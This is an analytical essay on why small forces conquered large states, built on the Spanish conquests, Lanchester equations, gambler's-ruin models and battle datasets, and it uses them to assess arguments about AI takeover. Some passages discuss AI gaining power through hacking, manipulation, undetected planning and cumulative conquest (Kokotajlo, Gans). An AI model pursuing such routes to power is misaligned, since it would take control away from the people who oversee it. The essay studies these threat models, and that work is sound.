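# How Much Starting Resources and Skill Explain Rapid Conquests in History, and What This Implies for AI Takeover

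## What the question is and how causes of conquest can be weighed

In 1532 the Spanish adventurer Francisco Pizarro led 168 soldiers into the Inca empire, a state of many millions of people along the Andes. He took its ruler, Atahualpa, hostage at their first meeting, and about a year later he held the capital, Cuzco. Historians have argued ever since about how such a small force could bring down the empire.

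A rapid conquest is the takeover of a large state, within a few years, by a force that begins with far fewer soldiers and far less wealth than the state it attacks. How well the Spanish conquest of the Incas fits this definition is open to dispute, because the Spanish were still putting down Inca resistance in 1572 and many Andean soldiers fought on their side. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of eight recent books, calls it misleading to ask how a few Spaniards beat huge Indigenous armies, since the victors were broad coalitions whose members had their own reasons for fighting. This is a fair complaint, but it doesn't explain how a few hundred newcomers ended up ruling the people who had fought beside them.

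The puzzle bears on a dispute about AI takeover, an outcome in which AI systems gain power over human affairs that people cannot take back. On one view, anyone who wants to seize power on that scale must first become stronger than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, offers the conquistadors as a counterexample. Instead of armies, an AI system might have cognitive superiority, meaning that it is better than its opponents at planning, learning, inventing, persuading and coordinating. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* lists some forms this could take, including hacking software across the world, manipulating people and making plans that nobody detects in time. Whether the conquistadors are good evidence for the danger depends on why they won.

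### Four candidate causes

Starting resources are the soldiers, money, weapons, territory and backing from home that a conqueror has at the outset. Afonso de Albuquerque, who had seized several ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, usually commanded about a thousand European soldiers. He received more reinforcements from home than Pizarro did.

Institutional technique covers the methods of fighting, supply, finance and diplomacy that a group has learned and can pass on, whoever leads it. By Albuquerque's day, the Portuguese had spent generations advancing around the African coast, taking ports and building forts, and a new captain could learn these methods from people who had used them.

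Individual brilliance is how much more ability a leader showed than an ordinary leader of the same force would have. Hernán Cortés, the conqueror of Mexico, is the usual candidate. In 1520 a Spanish force twice the size of his own landed on the coast to arrest him. He left 200 men to guard the captive Aztec emperor, took the newcomers by surprise, beat them and recruited the survivors into his army.

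Luck means helpful events that the conqueror neither caused nor could have counted on. Pizarro, for example, arrived during an Inca civil war and a devastating epidemic.

These categories overlap. Horses are a resource, but charging with forty of them also takes technique. The civil war was luck, but someone had to see how to exploit it. Conquest does not always require luck of that kind. Kokotajlo points out that neither plague nor civil war played a part in Albuquerque's success.

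### Three meanings of "how much"

Two historians who disagree about how much Pizarro's skill explained his victory may agree about what happened in Peru, because "how much" has at least three meanings and they may be using different ones.

One way to weigh the causes of a conquest is to ask what would have happened if an average leader had commanded the same force in the same situation. This replacement test rests on the idea that a cause is as strong as the difference it makes. Northcott (2012), in *Partial Explanations in Social Science*, measures that difference by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a stated alternative, with everything else the same. The result depends heavily on which alternative is chosen. In Northcott's example, a substitute's contribution to a sports team depends on which player they replace.

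Gautam Mukunda, a scholar of leadership, applies this reasoning to leaders. Big Think's *Measuring Lincoln* describes his measure of a leader's impact as the difference between what happened and what would have happened under the most likely alternative leader. By this measure, even a very able leader can have little impact. Jack Welch was by most accounts an enormously successful head of General Electric, but the company was also very good at picking managers, so the runner-up would probably have done very well too.

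The same may hold for Cortés. The historian Stefan Rinke, whose book Dyck reviews, grants him charisma and a talent for organising but sees him as typical of the minor Spanish nobles then seeking their fortunes across the Atlantic. If so, another of them might have done about as well, and Cortés's personal ability explains rather little. Ability in general could still explain more, because these men might have been unusually good at this kind of war as a group. Replacing Cortés with an average person might then have changed the outcome more than replacing him with an average conquistador.

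The timing of the swap also matters. An ordinary captain who replaced Cortés outside the Aztec capital in 1521, with the alliances already made, might well have won, but one who replaced him in Cuba in 1519 might have obeyed his orders and never marched inland.

Nobody can rerun the expedition to find out what would have happened under different conditions. Northcott (2008) argues in *Weighted Explanations in History* that such questions can have answers even when the answers are hard to find. One could estimate how many Iraqi children would have died without international sanctions by looking at Iraq before the sanctions and at similar countries that never faced them. The nearest equivalent for conquest is to look at other captains who led similar forces against similar enemies.

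A different claim is that a cause was necessary in a particular case. Northcott uses the example of Waterloo, assuming that neither the British nor the Prussians could have beaten Napoleon without the other. On that assumption, each army made the whole difference between winning and not winning, and this would still be true if the British had brought ten times as many men. Many causes are necessary in this sense. Pizarro certainly needed ships, and he may also have needed his horses, his interpreters and the Inca civil war.

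Testing for necessity means comparing a leader with no leader at all, while the replacement test compares the leader with an ordinary one. People who argue about great commanders often show that an army needed a leader and then conclude that it needed that particular leader. Pizarro's men would have failed with nobody in command, but this isn't evidence that they needed Pizarro rather than an ordinary commander.

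When statisticians ask how much a factor explains, they usually mean the share of variation it explains. For a table of many wars, this is the share of the differences in outcome that is associated with differences in, say, wealth or numbers of soldiers. It describes the wars in that table. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin 2006, first published in 1974) shows the problem with treating this share as a measure of causal power. Genes may account for little of the variation in a trait because they hardly affect it or because everyone in the population carries the same ones, and the calculation cannot distinguish between the two.

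Suppose that in an imaginary set of wars, a force's chance of conquest equals its resources multiplied by its skill, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Resources are either 0.1 or 0.9, skill is either 0.5 or 0.6, and every combination is equally common. Resources then account for about 98 percent of the variation in the chance of conquest, and skill for about 1 percent. If the two ranges are swapped, so that forces differ greatly in skill and only slightly in resources, the percentages swap too, although conquest still works the same way. Similarly, a sample of wars between armies with similar training will make training look unimportant.

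### Why the shares need not add up to 100

The conquest of Peru can't be divided into shares due to resources, skill and luck if these causes multiply. A force that lacks either weapons or a plan wins nothing, however good the other is. Lewontin illustrates the problem with two pairs of builders. If both men in a pair lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't work out how much of the wall each man built by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.

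Lewontin concludes that when causes interact, nobody can assign quantities to the separate causes of a single event. Northcott disagrees, and uses the rise of the Nazis to show why. He supposes, purely for illustration, that mass unemployment, Hitler's charisma and widespread anti-Semitism together gave a Nazi government a probability of 0.8. Without the unemployment the probability would have been 0.1, without the charisma 0.2, and without the anti-Semitism 0.3. The causes therefore made differences of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, which sum to 1.8, more than twice the original probability of 0.8.

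Northcott sees no contradiction in this, because the causes do not share a fixed amount of credit. Each figure reflects what would have happened if one cause had been missing and the others had remained in place. Without unemployment, anti-Semitism would have made much less difference.

This seems the right approach for conquest. Lewontin is correct that the causes of a single victory cannot be given shares, so it makes no clear sense to say that resources account for 70 percent of a conquest and skill for 30 percent. But one can still measure what each cause contributed in the presence of the others. For example, the claim that an average captain with the same men would have had a one in ten chance of success, compared with Pizarro's one in two, has a clear meaning even if the evidence for it is poor.

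The answer also depends on what one wants to explain. Northcott observes that short-run triggers may matter most in explaining why a war broke out when it did, while deeper causes matter more over a longer span. Pizarro may matter a great deal in explaining why the Inca empire fell in 1533, but much less in explaining why Europeans ruled Peru in 1600.

### Studying only the winners

Studying only the conquests that succeeded leads people to overrate whatever the winners had in common. Most people who wonder about conquest make this error, called selection on success, because they start with the famous conquerors. Even if Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque were all bold, boldness may not explain their success, since the captains who died attempting conquest may have been just as bold.

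Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, gives an example from economics. Many scholars had studied fast-growing countries such as South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore, noticed that their governments kept labour unions weak, and inferred that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Geddes scored countries on labour repression from 1 to 4 and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Among the East Asian countries, repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth. In a much wider sample of developing countries, it accounted for 7 percent, and the relationship was slightly negative. The East Asian sample was misleading even though it contained some slower-growing countries, because the region as a whole was growing unusually fast, so choosing it was close to choosing countries for their growth.

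Kokotajlo anticipates the charge that he cherry-picked the conquistadors. He replies that three astonishing conquerors from one small corner of Europe, within a few decades, can hardly be a coincidence. He adds that he had not heard of Albuquerque before writing, and found him by predicting that similar stories must exist and searching for them. This reply is evidence against pure luck, but it is a weaker answer to the problem of selection on success, since a search for stories of conquest will find the expeditions that succeeded. Kokotajlo also says that the conquistadors did not have many failures for every success. That claim matters most, and testing it would require a count of the failed expeditions.

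*Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, argues that the bias should worry even researchers who do not care whether their findings generalise. It matters even to someone who wants to understand only Pizarro, because saying that boldness won Peru assumes something about how bold captains usually fare. Small comparisons can still be useful if the cases are chosen well. In simulations by Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019), the best rule for choosing cases came almost a hundred times closer to the true effect than the worst.

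A related mistake is to infer skill from victory and then use the skill to explain the victory. If the only evidence of Pizarro's brilliance is that he won, saying he won because he was brilliant explains nothing. In *The Effectiveness of Military Organizations*, Millett, Murray and Watman (1987) argue that victory is a result of what an army does, not a characteristic of the army. They define effectiveness as the process by which armed forces turn resources into fighting power. By that standard, they judge that the Finns fought more effectively than the Soviets in the Winter War of 1939–40, although the Finns had far fewer resources and lost. They admit that the definition gives no exact score, but it lets historians call a loser skilful and a winner clumsy, which any account of skill must allow if it is to explain victories.

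The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz recognised this danger long before. In *On War*, he argues that even if theory holds that dividing an attack lowers the chance of success, a critic should not blame every failed divided attack on the division, or treat one successful divided attack as a refutation of the theory. He is equally cautious in judging Napoleon. In 1797 Napoleon relied on the terror his name inspired when he advanced towards Vienna, and he got a favourable peace. He relied on it again in 1812 and reached Moscow, but the campaign ended in disaster, so someone who studied only the 1797 campaign would overrate the method.

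Clausewitz also warns that the real causes of events in war are often unknown, because the people involved hid their motives or nobody recorded the decisive accident. This does harm when a writer treats the known causes as a full explanation. Soldiers and cannon are easier to count than judgement, and a captain who writes his own history has a strong motive to leave out the part luck played.

### Ability, experience and inherited knowledge

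Even a fair measure of skill would not separate ability from experience or from knowledge gained from others, because all three can look the same on the battlefield. A commander may outwit an opponent because he has greater ability, meaning that he would plan and learn better even if both had the same information and practice. He may instead succeed because he has done something similar before, or because he has learned from others how to do something he has never done himself.

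To separate the effect of equipment from that of skill, Kokotajlo imagines that Cortés had found 500 local warriors, given them all his equipment, trained them to use it expertly, and left. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, so he thinks equipment can't fully explain the conquest. He also doubts that the Spanish and Portuguese captains were all exceptional by nature, since so much talent is unlikely to have appeared in one small region at one time. He guesses, as a self-described non-expert, that they had better strategy and diplomacy because they had experience that their opponents lacked. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands.

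The thought experiment is useful, but it changes too many things at once. The 500 warriors would lack Spanish experience, resistance to smallpox, and the claim to speak for a distant king, which Kokotajlo himself thinks may have been crucial in getting Cortés and Pizarro an audience. If they failed, we would not know which of these differences caused the failure. The argument from clustering is stronger. Finding several successful conquerors from one place and time suggests that they shared something, and inborn genius is a poor candidate. But shared technique, weapons or luck would each produce a cluster.

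The difference between ability and experience matters for AI because a system might reason far better than any general and still have no practice at seizing power. Kokotajlo suggests that "perhaps" an intelligence advantage would bring the same benefits as an experience advantage. If his explanation of the conquistadors is right, their victories illustrate the value of practice, and the comparison with AI depends mostly on whether superior intelligence can substitute for it, which would still have to be shown.

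## Mathematical models of numbers, skill and repeated battles

If Pizarro's small force won Peru through ability or technique, its advantage must have been large. How large depends on how troop numbers affect who wins. Simple models leave out most of what happens in a war, but they show when skill matters a great deal and when it hardly matters.

### Lanchester's laws

In 1916 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for the losses that two armies inflict on each other. Here, R and G are the numbers of fighters left in a red army and a green army at any moment, and r and g are the effectiveness of a red and a green fighter, meaning how many enemies one fighter puts out of action in a given time.

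Lanchester's linear law applies to ancient hand-to-hand combat, which *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) treats as a series of one-on-one duels. Soldiers in the rear wait their turn, so the larger army has no more men fighting at once than the smaller one. For every r fighters that green loses, red loses g, and this quantity therefore stays the same from the start of the battle to the end:

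rR − gG

In this model, an army's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by its numbers, and the stronger army wins. A side outnumbered ten to one therefore needs fighters 10 times as effective just to break even.

With firearms, many soldiers can shoot at the same target. Each army's losses then depend on how many enemies are shooting and how well they shoot:

dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

Here dR/dt is the rate at which red's numbers change over time, and the minus sign means that they fall. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, divides one equation by the other and integrates to get the square law:

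rR² − gG² = constant

Under Lanchester's square law, an army's strength is the effectiveness of its soldiers multiplied by the square of their number. Numbers are squared because a larger army both does more damage and spreads the damage it suffers over more soldiers. A side outnumbered ten to one therefore needs soldiers 100 times as effective to be equally strong. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) explains that an army that lacks expertise can make up for it with a fairly small increase in numbers.

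A hundredfold advantage per soldier would be extraordinary. But the square law applies only when everyone fights at once, and a good commander can prevent that. In MacKay's example, red has twice as many fighters as green, and each green fighter is three times as effective as a red one. Red wins if the armies meet in one battle. But if green can fight the two halves of the red army one after the other, green wins and keeps nearly 60 percent of its force. In general, fighting an army in N equal parts, one after another, divides its strength by N.

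Under the square law, 100 soldiers fighting 1,000 need a hundredfold advantage if the thousand fight together, but only a tenfold one if they can face the enemy in ten groups of 100, one group at a time. If they can split the enemy into a hundred groups of ten, they need only be slightly better than their opponents. A commander's skill at dividing the enemy may therefore matter more than the soldiers' own skill.

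A crowded battlefield can have a similar effect. MacKay considers a small, highly effective force facing an enemy so numerous that most of its soldiers can't use their weapons, while the small force always has targets. Suppose 100 soldiers, each 50 times as effective as an opponent, face 1,000 in these conditions. When the smaller force is down to 50, the larger is down to about 80. Under the square law, the smaller force would have lost, because its soldiers would have needed to be 100 times as effective as their opponents.

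Allies matter too. MacKay shows that the strength of a mixed army under the square law is the average effectiveness of its fighters times the square of their total number. If 500 experts, each worth 20 ordinary soldiers, join 10,000 ordinary soldiers, the combined army is more than twice as strong as the 10,000 were alone, even though the experts by themselves have only a twentieth of the strength of the 10,000. It would then be true both that the experts were too few to matter on their own and that they doubled the army's strength. This may also apply to Cortés, whose army consisted mostly of local allies by the end.

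### How well the laws fit real battles

The laws fit real battles rather badly. The best results come from Iwo Jima, the Pacific island that American forces invaded in 1945. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, cites two studies that verified Lanchester's theory with data from that battle. But for Kursk, the 1943 tank battle between Germany and the Soviet Union, the square law predicted the course of the fighting less accurately than a simple average would have, according to a comparison in *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025).

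MacKay expected the square law to fit battle records poorly, because it describes constant slaughter without tactics, and nobody can keep accurate records in such conditions. Where good records exist, they probably describe a string of small engagements. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) instead attributes the poor fit to chance events, which Lanchester's equations leave out.

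Researchers have also used battle data to estimate which law fits best. In MacKay's description of a general model, a side's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by its numbers raised to a power, which is 1 for the linear law and 2 for the square law. The best-fitting values vary so much between battles that MacKay considers such models of little use for predicting the outcome of a particular one. One analysis of a range of battles implies a power of about 0.7. At that value, a side outnumbered ten to one would need only about five times its opponent's effectiveness to match its opponent's strength.

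Estimates of 5, 10 and 100 for the same problem are too far apart for us to know how much better Pizarro's men must have been. The laws are more useful for showing why it matters so much whether an army can bring all its soldiers into the fight.

### From strength to the chance of winning

In Lanchester's equations the stronger side always wins. A contest success function allows for luck by turning the two sides' strengths into each side's chance of winning. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, describe the version that economists of conflict use most, the ratio form. With weights for effectiveness, side 1's chance is

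P₁ = a₁M₁^μ / (a₁M₁^μ + a₂M₂^μ)

M₁ and M₂ are the sizes of the two forces, and a₁ and a₂ are their effectiveness. The exponent μ (mu) measures how decisive an advantage in size is. When μ is close to zero, size hardly matters. When μ is very large, the stronger side almost always wins. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) points out that Lanchester's equations are the extreme case of this.

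If the forces are equal in size, only effectiveness matters. A side that is 1.5 times as effective as its opponent wins 1.5/(1.5 + 1), or 60 percent, of such battles.

Hwang estimated μ from real battles. For 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe, it was about 0.70, so an army twice as large as an otherwise equal opponent would win about 62 percent of the time. For 188 observations from the Second World War, it was 3.42, which would raise the figure to 91 percent. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, because the later one is based on ratios of combat power instead of counts of soldiers. The lower estimate may also understate the importance of numbers, since a small army that chose to fight probably had another advantage, such as good ground. Still, it suggests that before modern weapons a smaller army had a reasonable chance of winning any one battle.

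Hirshleifer criticises the ratio form because it implies that a side that puts up no resistance loses everything, however small the attacking force. He proposes an alternative in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts, so that even a side that makes no effort keeps something. He expects this form to suit wars in which the losers have refuges and the victors tire or become distracted. Peru after 1533 seems to fit, since Inca resistance lasted almost forty years.

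### Conquest as a series of bets

A conquest usually takes more than one battle, and each victory may supply soldiers, money or allies for the next. A simple model of this process is the gambler's ruin problem, in which a gambler bets one coin at a time until he has either lost all his coins or won all the coins in the game.

Suppose that the world consists of N equal units of territory and that a conquering state starts with i of them. It fights one battle at a time, always for one unit, and wins each with probability p and loses with probability q = 1 − p. Its chance of eventually taking everything is

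P = (1 − (q/p)^i) / (1 − (q/p)^N)

If p is one half, the formula does not apply and the chance is i/N. In a world of 100 units, the results are as follows.

| Conqueror and opponents | Starting with 1 unit | Starting with 5 units |
|---|---|---|
| Wins 50% of battles, meets opponents singly | 1% | 5% |
| Wins 55% of battles, meets opponents singly | 18% | 63% |
| Wins 60% of battles, meets opponents singly | 33% | 87% |
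| 1.5 times as effective, all opponents fight as one | 1.5% | 7% |

A modest edge in each battle becomes a very large one over a long series. A fighter who starts with five units and wins 60 percent of battles has the same chance of winning the series as one who starts with 87 units and wins half. Skill and resources also strengthen each other. Four extra units raise the chance of winning the series by 54 percentage points for the more skilled fighter, but by only 4 points for the fighter who wins half the battles.

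The size of the world hardly affects the chances of a conqueror that wins more battles than it loses. One that starts with a single unit and wins 60 percent of its battles takes everything about a third of the time, whether there are 100 units or 1,000. Nearly all the danger comes at the beginning, because a single defeat can destroy a small force but barely hurts a large one. About two-thirds of conquerors with exactly the same ability would fail, most of them early, so looking only at successful conquerors could greatly overstate how reliably that ability leads to conquest.

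In the last row of the table, the other 99 units fight as one. Using the ratio form with μ equal to 1, the conqueror's chance of winning is 1.5/(1.5 + 99), or about 1.5 percent. With the same skill in the row above, it won a third of the time. The value of skill therefore depends heavily on whether the conqueror can fight its opponents one at a time.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The 87 percent figure is for eventual conquest, however long it takes. A conqueror that starts with five units and succeeds needs about 470 battles on average, which is too many to fight in a few years.

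A rapid conqueror has to risk more in each battle, which makes skill less reliable. If it risks everything it has each time against an equal force, or only as much as it needs to complete the conquest, five victories in a row are enough. But its chance of taking everything falls from 87 percent to about 12 percent, while an even fighter's chance stays at 5 percent. A small edge becomes reliable through repetition, as it does for a casino. Conquerors who took whole states in a handful of battles must therefore have had a much larger edge than this, a lot of luck, or a way of winning far more than they risked. Pizarro may have had such a way, because capturing Atahualpa gave him power over much more than the troops he had beaten.

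It is also doubtful that a conqueror's edge stays constant, because a state that absorbs its victims should find each new one easier to beat. In another version of the model, the conqueror brings its whole army to every battle, still meets the others one at a time, and gives up one unit whenever it loses. A head start then matters much more than skill. With μ equal to 1, a conqueror that starts with one unit and is only as effective as its opponents conquers everyone 37 percent of the time, and one that is 1.5 times as effective does so 51 percent of the time. If they start with five units, both succeed more than 99 percent of the time.

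But the 37 percent can't hold for all hundred units, since only one of them can end up with everything. The figure assumes a single conqueror among 99 neighbours who never attack anyone. Real neighbours also try to expand, and some of them will be growing too.

Battles in the same war are not independent either. The same weapons, commander and diseases are present in each, so a conqueror who lacks the expected advantage will lack it in every battle. Suppose the conqueror's chance of winning each battle is either 70 percent or 50 percent throughout the war, with both equally likely. The average is still 60 percent, but the chance of starting with five units and taking everything drops from 87 percent to about 52 percent.

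The model also treats everything the conqueror takes as fully usable in the next battle. In practice, conquered people may desert or rebel, and territory needs garrisons. A state that wins 60 percent of its battles and loses a whole unit in each defeat must turn at least two-thirds of each conquered unit into usable strength to avoid shrinking on average. If it can use only half, its chance of taking the whole world is close to zero. Political skill in winning over the defeated may therefore matter as much as skill in battle.

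Finally, opponents learn. If the others have permanently caught up by the time the conqueror holds 20 units, its chance of success falls to about 17 percent. This gives the conqueror a reason to move quickly, which conflicts with the advantage of fighting many small battles.

### Coalitions and the limits of growth

A coalition doesn't need to include everyone to stop a conqueror. If the conqueror is 1.5 times as effective, three defenders can match two attackers. When it holds five units, eight of its neighbours would be enough. But once it holds more than 40 of the 100 units, all the others together can't match it, so the coalition has to form before then.

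Early on, most states are not yet in danger and would rather let others do the fighting. Hwang discusses the economist Mancur Olson's argument that this free-rider problem gets worse as a group gets larger. If Olson is right, a conqueror may be safer among a hundred small states than among three large ones. Hwang disputes this as a general rule and shows in a model that large groups can punish defectors more easily because many members can attack one defector at the same time.

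Weaker parties may also resist harder than their size suggests. Hirshleifer (1991) argues in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith make the same case in a later chapter of the same title in a handbook of experimental economics. The richer side improves its relative position only when conflict is decisive enough, which in the ratio form means a high μ.

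The paradox could help a conqueror at first and hurt it later. A few hundred adventurers with nothing to go back to can commit everything to fighting, while an empire must keep most of its people farming. Once the adventurers are rich, they have less reason to fight hard than their remaining enemies. However, the argument may not apply to wars between states. *The paradox of power revisited* (Cruz and Torrens, 2019) presents a model in which the paradox holds for conflict within a group but not between groups.

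The economists David Levine and Salvatore Modica (2021) start from the opposite expectation, that the strong will grow stronger. They write in *The Handbook of Historical Economics* that luck matters in conflict but "success begets success", because taking a city or province strengthens the winner and weakens the loser. One side should eventually win outright and become a hegemon, a single state that rules its whole region. By their count, hegemonies prevailed about 37 percent of the time in China, India and Europe over roughly two thousand years before the industrial revolution.

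Levine and Modica explain why the figure is only 37 percent by pointing to outsiders, such as the Mongols in their deserts or the English behind their sea, who could attack the main contenders but were hard to attack in return. An outsider may help the weaker side, or take advantage when the leading state is busy elsewhere. Their earlier paper (Levine and Modica 2016) concludes that without intervention, conflict generally ends with the defeat of the weak, and that strong enough intervention can prevent this. In their data on modern wars, conflicts without outside intervention ended in about four or five years, usually with a clear winner, while those with intervention could last for decades.

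Outsiders could also decide what kind of balance survives. *Survival of the Weakest* (Levine and Modica, 2022) finds three possible results of long conflict: a hegemony that exploits its people, a balance between exploitative states, or a balance between more inclusive ones. It uses this theory to explain why China often had a hegemon and Europe seldom did. The account is plausible, but three regions are very few cases for a theory that also relies on geography, weapons and political institutions. The comparison of wars is more persuasive because it has more cases, though outsiders may choose to join wars that would have been long anyway.

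Levine and Modica also expect hegemonies to fall suddenly. Rebels and invaders attack repeatedly, and nearly all of them fail, until one attacks when the state is unusually weak. On this view, the rebel who finally succeeds may be no more able than the many who failed before him, only luckier in his timing.

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) applies a model of cumulative conquest to AI. Gans ranks people by strength and lets anyone take everything from anyone weaker. An AI system starts at the bottom with no resources and must use what it has already taken to increase its strength. It can take everything only if its gains from the people below always cover the resources needed for the next step, and if it can take from the weakest person without using any resources. Gans notes that philosophers usually suggest persuasion or trade as the way to take that first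 step.

Gans assumes that an agent loses nothing by using power and that people cannot form coalitions. The gambler's ruin model also favors the conqueror most under these conditions. If people could pool their strength, the AI system would have to be stronger than all of them combined before it had taken anything from anyone.

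## Do numbers, wealth and weapons predict who wins?

Equations can show how much numbers would matter under given assumptions, but we need records of real wars to find out their actual effect. The simplest test is to measure each side's strength before the fighting and count how often the stronger side won.

Most researchers measure strength with the Composite Indicator of National Capability, or CINC. *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes it as a country's share of the world total across six things: military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, energy use, population and urban population. The capability ratio is a country's score divided by the sum of its own and its opponent's scores. A country with three times its opponent's score has a ratio of 0.75.

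Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the capability ratio predicts the outcomes of militarised disputes, which range from threats of force to full wars, barely better than random guessing. They then built a new measure from the same data, using machine learning to work out how each of the six components was related to past results instead of adding them up in a fixed way. Their Dispute Outcome Expectations score estimates each side's chance of winning if two countries fight, and it predicts outcomes about ten times better than the capability ratio does.

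The new score contains no information about generals, training or morale, so much of the old ratio's failure must have come from a bad formula. That failure therefore doesn't show that material strength is irrelevant. Although the new score is ten times better than the old ratio, it may still not be very good, because the old ratio predicted almost nothing. The new score may also reflect more than material strength, since figures for steel, energy and urban population show which countries are industrial, and industrial countries may train their soldiers better.

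Total resources can be a poor guide to who wins a war. In the Opium Wars of the mid-nineteenth century, China's economy and defence budget were more than twice the size of Britain's, and it had 800,000 soldiers while Britain sent 7,000. China lost, partly because it needed far more of its output just to feed and police its people. Britain comes out well ahead if power is measured by multiplying a country's total output by its output per head. Another recent measure, which *The Balance of Power and War* credits to Anders, Fariss and Markowitz, subtracts the cost of the population's bare subsistence from total output.

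### How often the stronger side wins

The usual measures should predict the winner when one side is much stronger, even if they are too crude to separate fairly equal opponents. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguin-Toft examined 200 such lopsided wars fought since 1800 and found that the stronger side won 71.5 percent.

The gaps in strength may have been smaller than the five-to-one threshold suggests. Arreguin-Toft multiplies each side's population by the size of its armed forces, then halves the result for the stronger side, because great powers have commitments elsewhere. He includes a war if the stronger side's halved figure is at least five times the weaker side's. A country with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its opponent passes this test, because 3.2 times 3.2 is about 10 and half of that is about 5, but this is a much smaller numerical advantage than the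 Inca had over Pizarro.

The stronger side has also become less likely to win. It won 88.2 percent of these wars between 1800 and 1849, 79.5 percent between 1850 and 1899, 65.1 percent between 1900 and 1949, and 48.8 percent between 1950 and 1999. Something other than population and army size must have changed. Arreguin-Toft considers the spread of modern weapons, the rise of nationalism and the growing share of strong states that were democracies, but he explains the trend by strategy. A direct approach tries to destroy the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect approach, such as guerrilla war, tries to wear down the enemy's will to fight. He argues that the weaker side does best when the two sides use opposite approaches, because the war then drags on and the stronger side loses patience.

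The book's main result, as reproduced in a 2013 reading note from the French Ministry of Defence, is that the stronger side won 76.8 percent of the 151 wars in which both sides used the same approach, but only 36.4 percent of the 22 in which they used opposite ones. This is a large difference, though it rests on few cases. In absolute numbers, the stronger side lost 14 wars in which the approaches were opposite and 35 in which they matched. Mismatched strategy could explain at most the first 14 defeats, which leaves most of the upsets unexplained.

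These upsets are weak evidence that small forces can conquer large states. In the book's two main cases, the Vietnam War and the Soviet war in Afghanistan, the weaker side outlasted an occupier until it withdrew. It didn't have to take over the occupier's country, whereas Pizarro had to capture the Inca capital, Cuzco.

### Money in European wars

Bernardino de Mendoza, a sixteenth-century Spanish soldier and diplomat, thought that "victory will go to whoever possesses the last escudo", a gold coin. *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (Gennaioli and Voth, 2015) tested this idea on 374 European battles between 1500 and 1800, using the tax revenue of the states involved.

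Mendoza's view seems to fit battles after 1650 better than those of his own time. Before 1650, the richer state won fewer than half of its battles, and being much richer did not help. Some battles were draws, so the poorer state did not necessarily win more often. After 1650, the richer state won more often than the poorer one, and its chances improved as its lead in revenue grew. At most, it was about three times as likely to win.

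Gennaioli and Voth attribute the change to the "Military Revolution", a series of innovations that made war far more expensive. Cannon could bring down in hours a medieval fortress that had once withstood a year-long siege. Engineers responded with brick-faced earthen bulwarks, which could absorb cannon fire but were enormously expensive. Rulers also began to keep permanent armies and drill them year-round. Because a territory now had many strong fortresses, an attacker who won a battle still had to take them one by one, which made rapid conquest within Europe harder and more expensive.

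The evidence for a turning point around 1650 is weaker than these averages suggest. When Gennaioli and Voth also account for population, allies and whether the battle was at sea, only 38 of the earlier battles have enough data. The estimated effect of revenue in their model is 0.45 for the earlier period and 0.62 for the later one. Both estimates are so uncertain that the difference could easily be due to chance. The later estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, which is looser than the usual 5 percent.

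Over the whole period, money had a moderate effect on who won battles. Widening the revenue gap by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation in the data, raised the richer side's chance of winning a battle from 54.5 to 62.8 percent. An edge of this size would hardly decide one battle, but it mattered a great deal over a long series in the gambler's ruin model. Differences in population had no clear effect.

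Conquered territory could also help pay for more war. During the Seven Years' War, Frederick the Great of Prussia extracted enough from occupied Saxony, Mecklenburg and Pomerania to cover between a third and a half of the war's cost. After taking Silesia from Austria in 1740, Prussia more than doubled the taxes collected there. Conquests can fund further conquests in this way only if the conqueror can administer the territory well enough to collect the money.

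In Gennaioli and Voth's model, the importance of money also affects who attacks. If money decides wars, the richer ruler has more reason to attack because he will probably win. If it matters little, the poorer ruler has more reason, since he has a fair chance of winning and would gain more revenue than he risks. The conquistadors had a similar incentive because they had little to lose and the empires they attacked were full of gold. But the study's battles were between European powers with broadly similar weapons, so the weak effect of money before 1650 is not evidence that wealth was unimportant in Peru.

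### Rich societies and effective soldiers

Tax revenue measures how much a state can spend, but some armies get more fighting power from the same money than others. In *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, Biddle and Long looked for the reasons in 381 battles fought since 1900. They compared armies by their loss-exchange ratio, the attacker's casualties divided by the defender's. They concluded that democracies appeared to fight well largely because they had better-educated people, more harmonious relations between soldiers and civilian leaders, and a Western cultural background.

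However, countries with these characteristics also tend to be rich. Once Biddle and Long's analysis includes income per head, richer countries have better loss ratios, and education and most of the cultural differences no longer have a statistically significant effect. For example, Israel's record against its Arab opponents no longer needs a cultural explanation. Recent coups are still associated with poor performance, and so, surprisingly, is democracy. The link between income and effectiveness also appears in a separate set of wars between pairs of countries, and it remains when the analysis includes only one battle a month between the same two opponents.

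Military spending per soldier matters much less. It is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for income and the other factors, which suggests that a poor country cannot simply buy an effective army. In the mid-1930s, Fascist Italy spent more on defence than Britain, France or the United States, but its industry was too weak to keep its equipment up to date. It entered the Second World War with 3.5-ton tanks carrying two machine guns, when Allied tanks weighed 20 tons.

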